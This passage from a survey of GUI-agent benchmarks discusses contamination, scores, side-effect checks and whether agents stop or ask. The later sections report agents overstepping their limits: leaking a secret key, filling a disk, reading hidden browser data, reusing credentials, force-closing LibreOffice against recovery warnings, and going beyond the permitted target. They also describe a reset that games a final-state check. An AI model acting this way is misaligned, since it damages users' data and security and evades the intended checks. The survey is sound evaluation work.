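Models may have seen the benchmark itself as well as the help articles. Dong and colleagues point out that a benchmark's instructions and reference answers can enter training data, and that an agent with web access can find them during a test. Blocking web access prevents the second problem in tasks that don't need the web. DocOS agents have to search the web, so an evaluator would instead have to log the pages that the agent opens and exclude runs in which it finds the benchmark's own records.

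The duplicate Clock icons on PixelHelp's home screen can help test whether a model has memorised the recordings. If a model with no examples in its prompt chooses the annotator's icon far more often than chance across many such pairs, it has probably seen the data or learned some habit that annotators share.

To separate memory from reading, researchers could change the interface and keep the task. In a copy of the Settings app, for instance, the Wi-Fi switch could move to a new menu with a different name. The results would then depend on what the agent relies on:

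| Test | Agent that relies on memory | Agent that relies on the article |
|---|---|---|
| Original interface, no article | Succeeds | Has to explore |
| Changed interface, no article | Has to explore | Has to explore |
| Changed interface, updated article | May follow the old steps | Succeeds |
| Changed interface, old article | Likely to go wrong | Likely to go wrong unless it notices the mismatch |

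The changed interface might be harder to use, so people should also try both versions. The 29% of UGIF articles that no longer matched the phone are a natural example of the last row. Spider2-V's annotators changed details of the tutorials, such as the sample project, but an agent that remembered where the menus were would still have had an advantage. Researchers could also collect articles about features that vendors introduced after a model's training ended. Vendors publish such articles all the time, though a new feature can appear in a familiar menu.

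Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OSExpert*, tested agents on unfamiliar interfaces. Their benchmark has 113 tasks in six applications. One is Tableau, a charting program that is rare in agents' training material. Another is MiniWord, a text editor the team built with unusual layouts and icons so that agents couldn't rely on what they knew of similar programs. Liu and colleagues report that agents' skills transferred poorly to unfamiliar interfaces and that agents struggled to identify the right elements.

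This fits the idea that agents depend on remembered conventions, but it doesn't show that they depend on remembered help articles, since unusual icons can also slow down people who have never read a manual. Tableau differs from a text editor in the work it does as well as in its appearance. MiniWord is a better test because editing text is familiar. Running identical tasks in MiniWord and in an ordinary editor would be the cleanest comparison.

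In the same study, an agent learned new software without any documentation. It tried one control after another, and before each attempt it restarted the program and replayed its stored actions to get back to the right screen. It saved the sequences that worked as skills and combined them for longer tasks. On long tasks, the best existing agents scored about 10%, and this one scored about 30%. Exploration can therefore partly replace a help article, as it did for the Windows system of 2010, but someone has to run it again for each new program.

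### The strongest agents in late 2026

No one seems to have published results for the strongest current agents on PixelHelp, UGIF or DocOS. Three general benchmarks give the best indication of how these agents would do.

AndroidWorld tests agents on short phone tasks in a live emulator, and the best agents had passed 90% by December 2025, according to Kong and colleagues. OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, tests mostly short desktop tasks. As of June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 85.0% and GPT-5.5 had scored 78.7%, according to figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the AI companies' own documents. People score 72.4%. Aggarwal and colleagues later ran tests on 50 OSWorld tasks, which they had chosen to reproduce the scores and rankings of the whole benchmark. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 91.6%, with credit for partly completed tasks.

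OSWorld 2.0 is much harder than the original OSWorld. Its median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. In one of its 108 tasks, an agent has to claim travel expenses through an old web portal. It must follow a guide in a PDF, match receipts to bank charges, find employee details in an earlier claim and respond to an email that arrives while it is working. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, so an agent can earn partial credit without finishing.

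| Agent | Version of OSWorld 2.0 | Fully completed | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52 selected tasks | | 76.9% |

The June figures come from *OSWorld 2.0*, the August ones from Anthropic's results as reproduced by the software company Vellum, and the last row from Aggarwal and colleagues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are presumably partial-credit scores, since the first is close to Aggarwal and colleagues' result. The benchmark's designers advise comparing scores only within one version, so the doubling from 20.6% to 41.7% may be partly due to changes in the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the November models as better at computer use, so agents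 have probably improved again since.

A typical help article describes a task much closer to a two-minute OSWorld task than to a 1.6-hour workflow. The strongest agents would therefore probably complete most short documented tasks in common desktop and Android software, at least where the article is correct. The main exceptions are likely to be tasks in specialist programs and on platforms where agents are weaker, such as iOS in OS-Omni.

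Short documented tasks are of little use for ranking the strongest agents. At a success rate of 91%, a benchmark the size of PixelHelp has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and many of the remaining failures could be checker errors. The tasks are still useful for testing small models that run on a phone, for testing agents in unfamiliar languages, and for checking that an update hasn't broken something.

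Help documents also appear in longer tasks. In 22 of OSWorld 2.0's tasks, the agent must learn a procedure from a written guide, a video or earlier finished work and apply it to new material. For example, a guide to a US visa form is open in one browser tab and the form in another, and some fields apply only under conditions the guide explains. Videos are the hardest source because agents see them as separate still images and lose the timing of what happens between them.

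### Damage that a passing score can hide

Imagine an agent that turns on Wi-Fi by first resetting all the phone's network settings. Wi-Fi is on at the end, so a final-state check passes the run, but the phone has lost its saved networks and passwords. A better check would also compare the rest of the phone's settings before and after:

changed settings ⊆ allowed changes

For this task, the only allowed changes would be to the Wi-Fi setting and anything that follows from it automatically, such as the name of the connected network. A help article describes the intended changes, so it can help builders list the allowed ones. Data on a company's servers would need a separate check.

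*OSWorld 2.0* has such checks for some tasks and reports the results separately from the main score. The problems they cover include leaked passwords, damaged documents, full disks and weakened security settings. One agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a site for sharing code, as instructed, but included a file with a secret access key. Another saw that about 398 MB of disk space remained and downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway, which filled the disk.

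The team also reviewed all the runs of two models for unsafe methods. These are the numbers of tasks, out of 108 for each model, in which each behaviour occurred:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading hidden browser data | 14 | 14 |
| Reading an application's database | 2 | 0 |
| Changing the system environment | 6 | 35 |
| Forcing an application to close | 11 | 12 |
| Changing an application's internal data directly | 6 | 1 |
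| Using hidden programming interfaces | 6 | 3 |
| Reusing login credentials | 7 | 5 |

The first two behaviours occurred in about 14% of runs and one or more of the others in about 33%. Some cases did no harm, and some users would welcome a faster method. But in one run an agent repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close and ignored its warnings about recovering documents, so a real user could have lost unsaved work. Both models now have successors, so the counts are a better guide to what evaluators should look for than to how current agents behave.

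OpenAI has tested newer models on a related problem: whether they go beyond the target they have permission to work on when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but on a single test that OpenAI designed after an earlier incident and that doesn't cover ordinary carelessness, such as filling a disk.

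### Stopping and asking

Most scores give an agent no credit for stopping when a help article is wrong. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, 36 of the 122 genuine failures came from agents that kept repeating an action with no effect. One clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times on a page that showed "No Results". An agent that doesn't notice an unchanged screen is also unlikely to recognize an outdated article.

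A final-state check gives such an agent the same score as one that stops after the second click. *OSExpert*'s agent stops early if a task needs a function that it repeatedly failed to use while exploring. Liu and colleagues present this mainly as a way to save time, but it would also help when an article describes a feature that no longer works.

UGIF's recordings that end in a declared error are examples of tasks in which an agent should stop. Benchmark builders could mix them with ordinary tasks, much as *MEGA-GUI* mixed impossible and possible instructions. They would have to report scores for the two groups separately, because a single average would not show whether an agent gives up too easily.

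Irreversible steps raise a similar problem. A help article on erasing a phone can warn the reader to back up their data, and a careful assistant would ask whether they had done so before the last tap. UGIF lets an agent prompt the user, but if the recording doesn't include that question, an agent that asks it fails exact match, while one that follows the recording without asking passes. In a live benchmark without a simulated user, nobody answers the question, and the agent either goes ahead or leaves the task unfinished.

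*OSWorld 2.0* includes a simulated user, a language model that answers questions from a fixed set of facts. In a visa task, the financial certificate shows $12,000 but the programme costs $18,000, so the agent should ask for a new certificate before it submits the application. Weaker agents submitted incomplete applications. Only six of the 108 tasks require the agent to contact the user. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% of the credit on those tasks and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%, but six tasks are too few to rank the two models.

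These tasks mostly concern missing or inconsistent information. Even an agent that has all the information it needs ought to ask before erasing a phone, because the user can't undo a mistake. To measure whether agents do this, an evaluator would have to record whether the agent asked before the irreversible tap. The evaluator would also have to count unnecessary questions, so that an agent couldn't score well by asking before every step.
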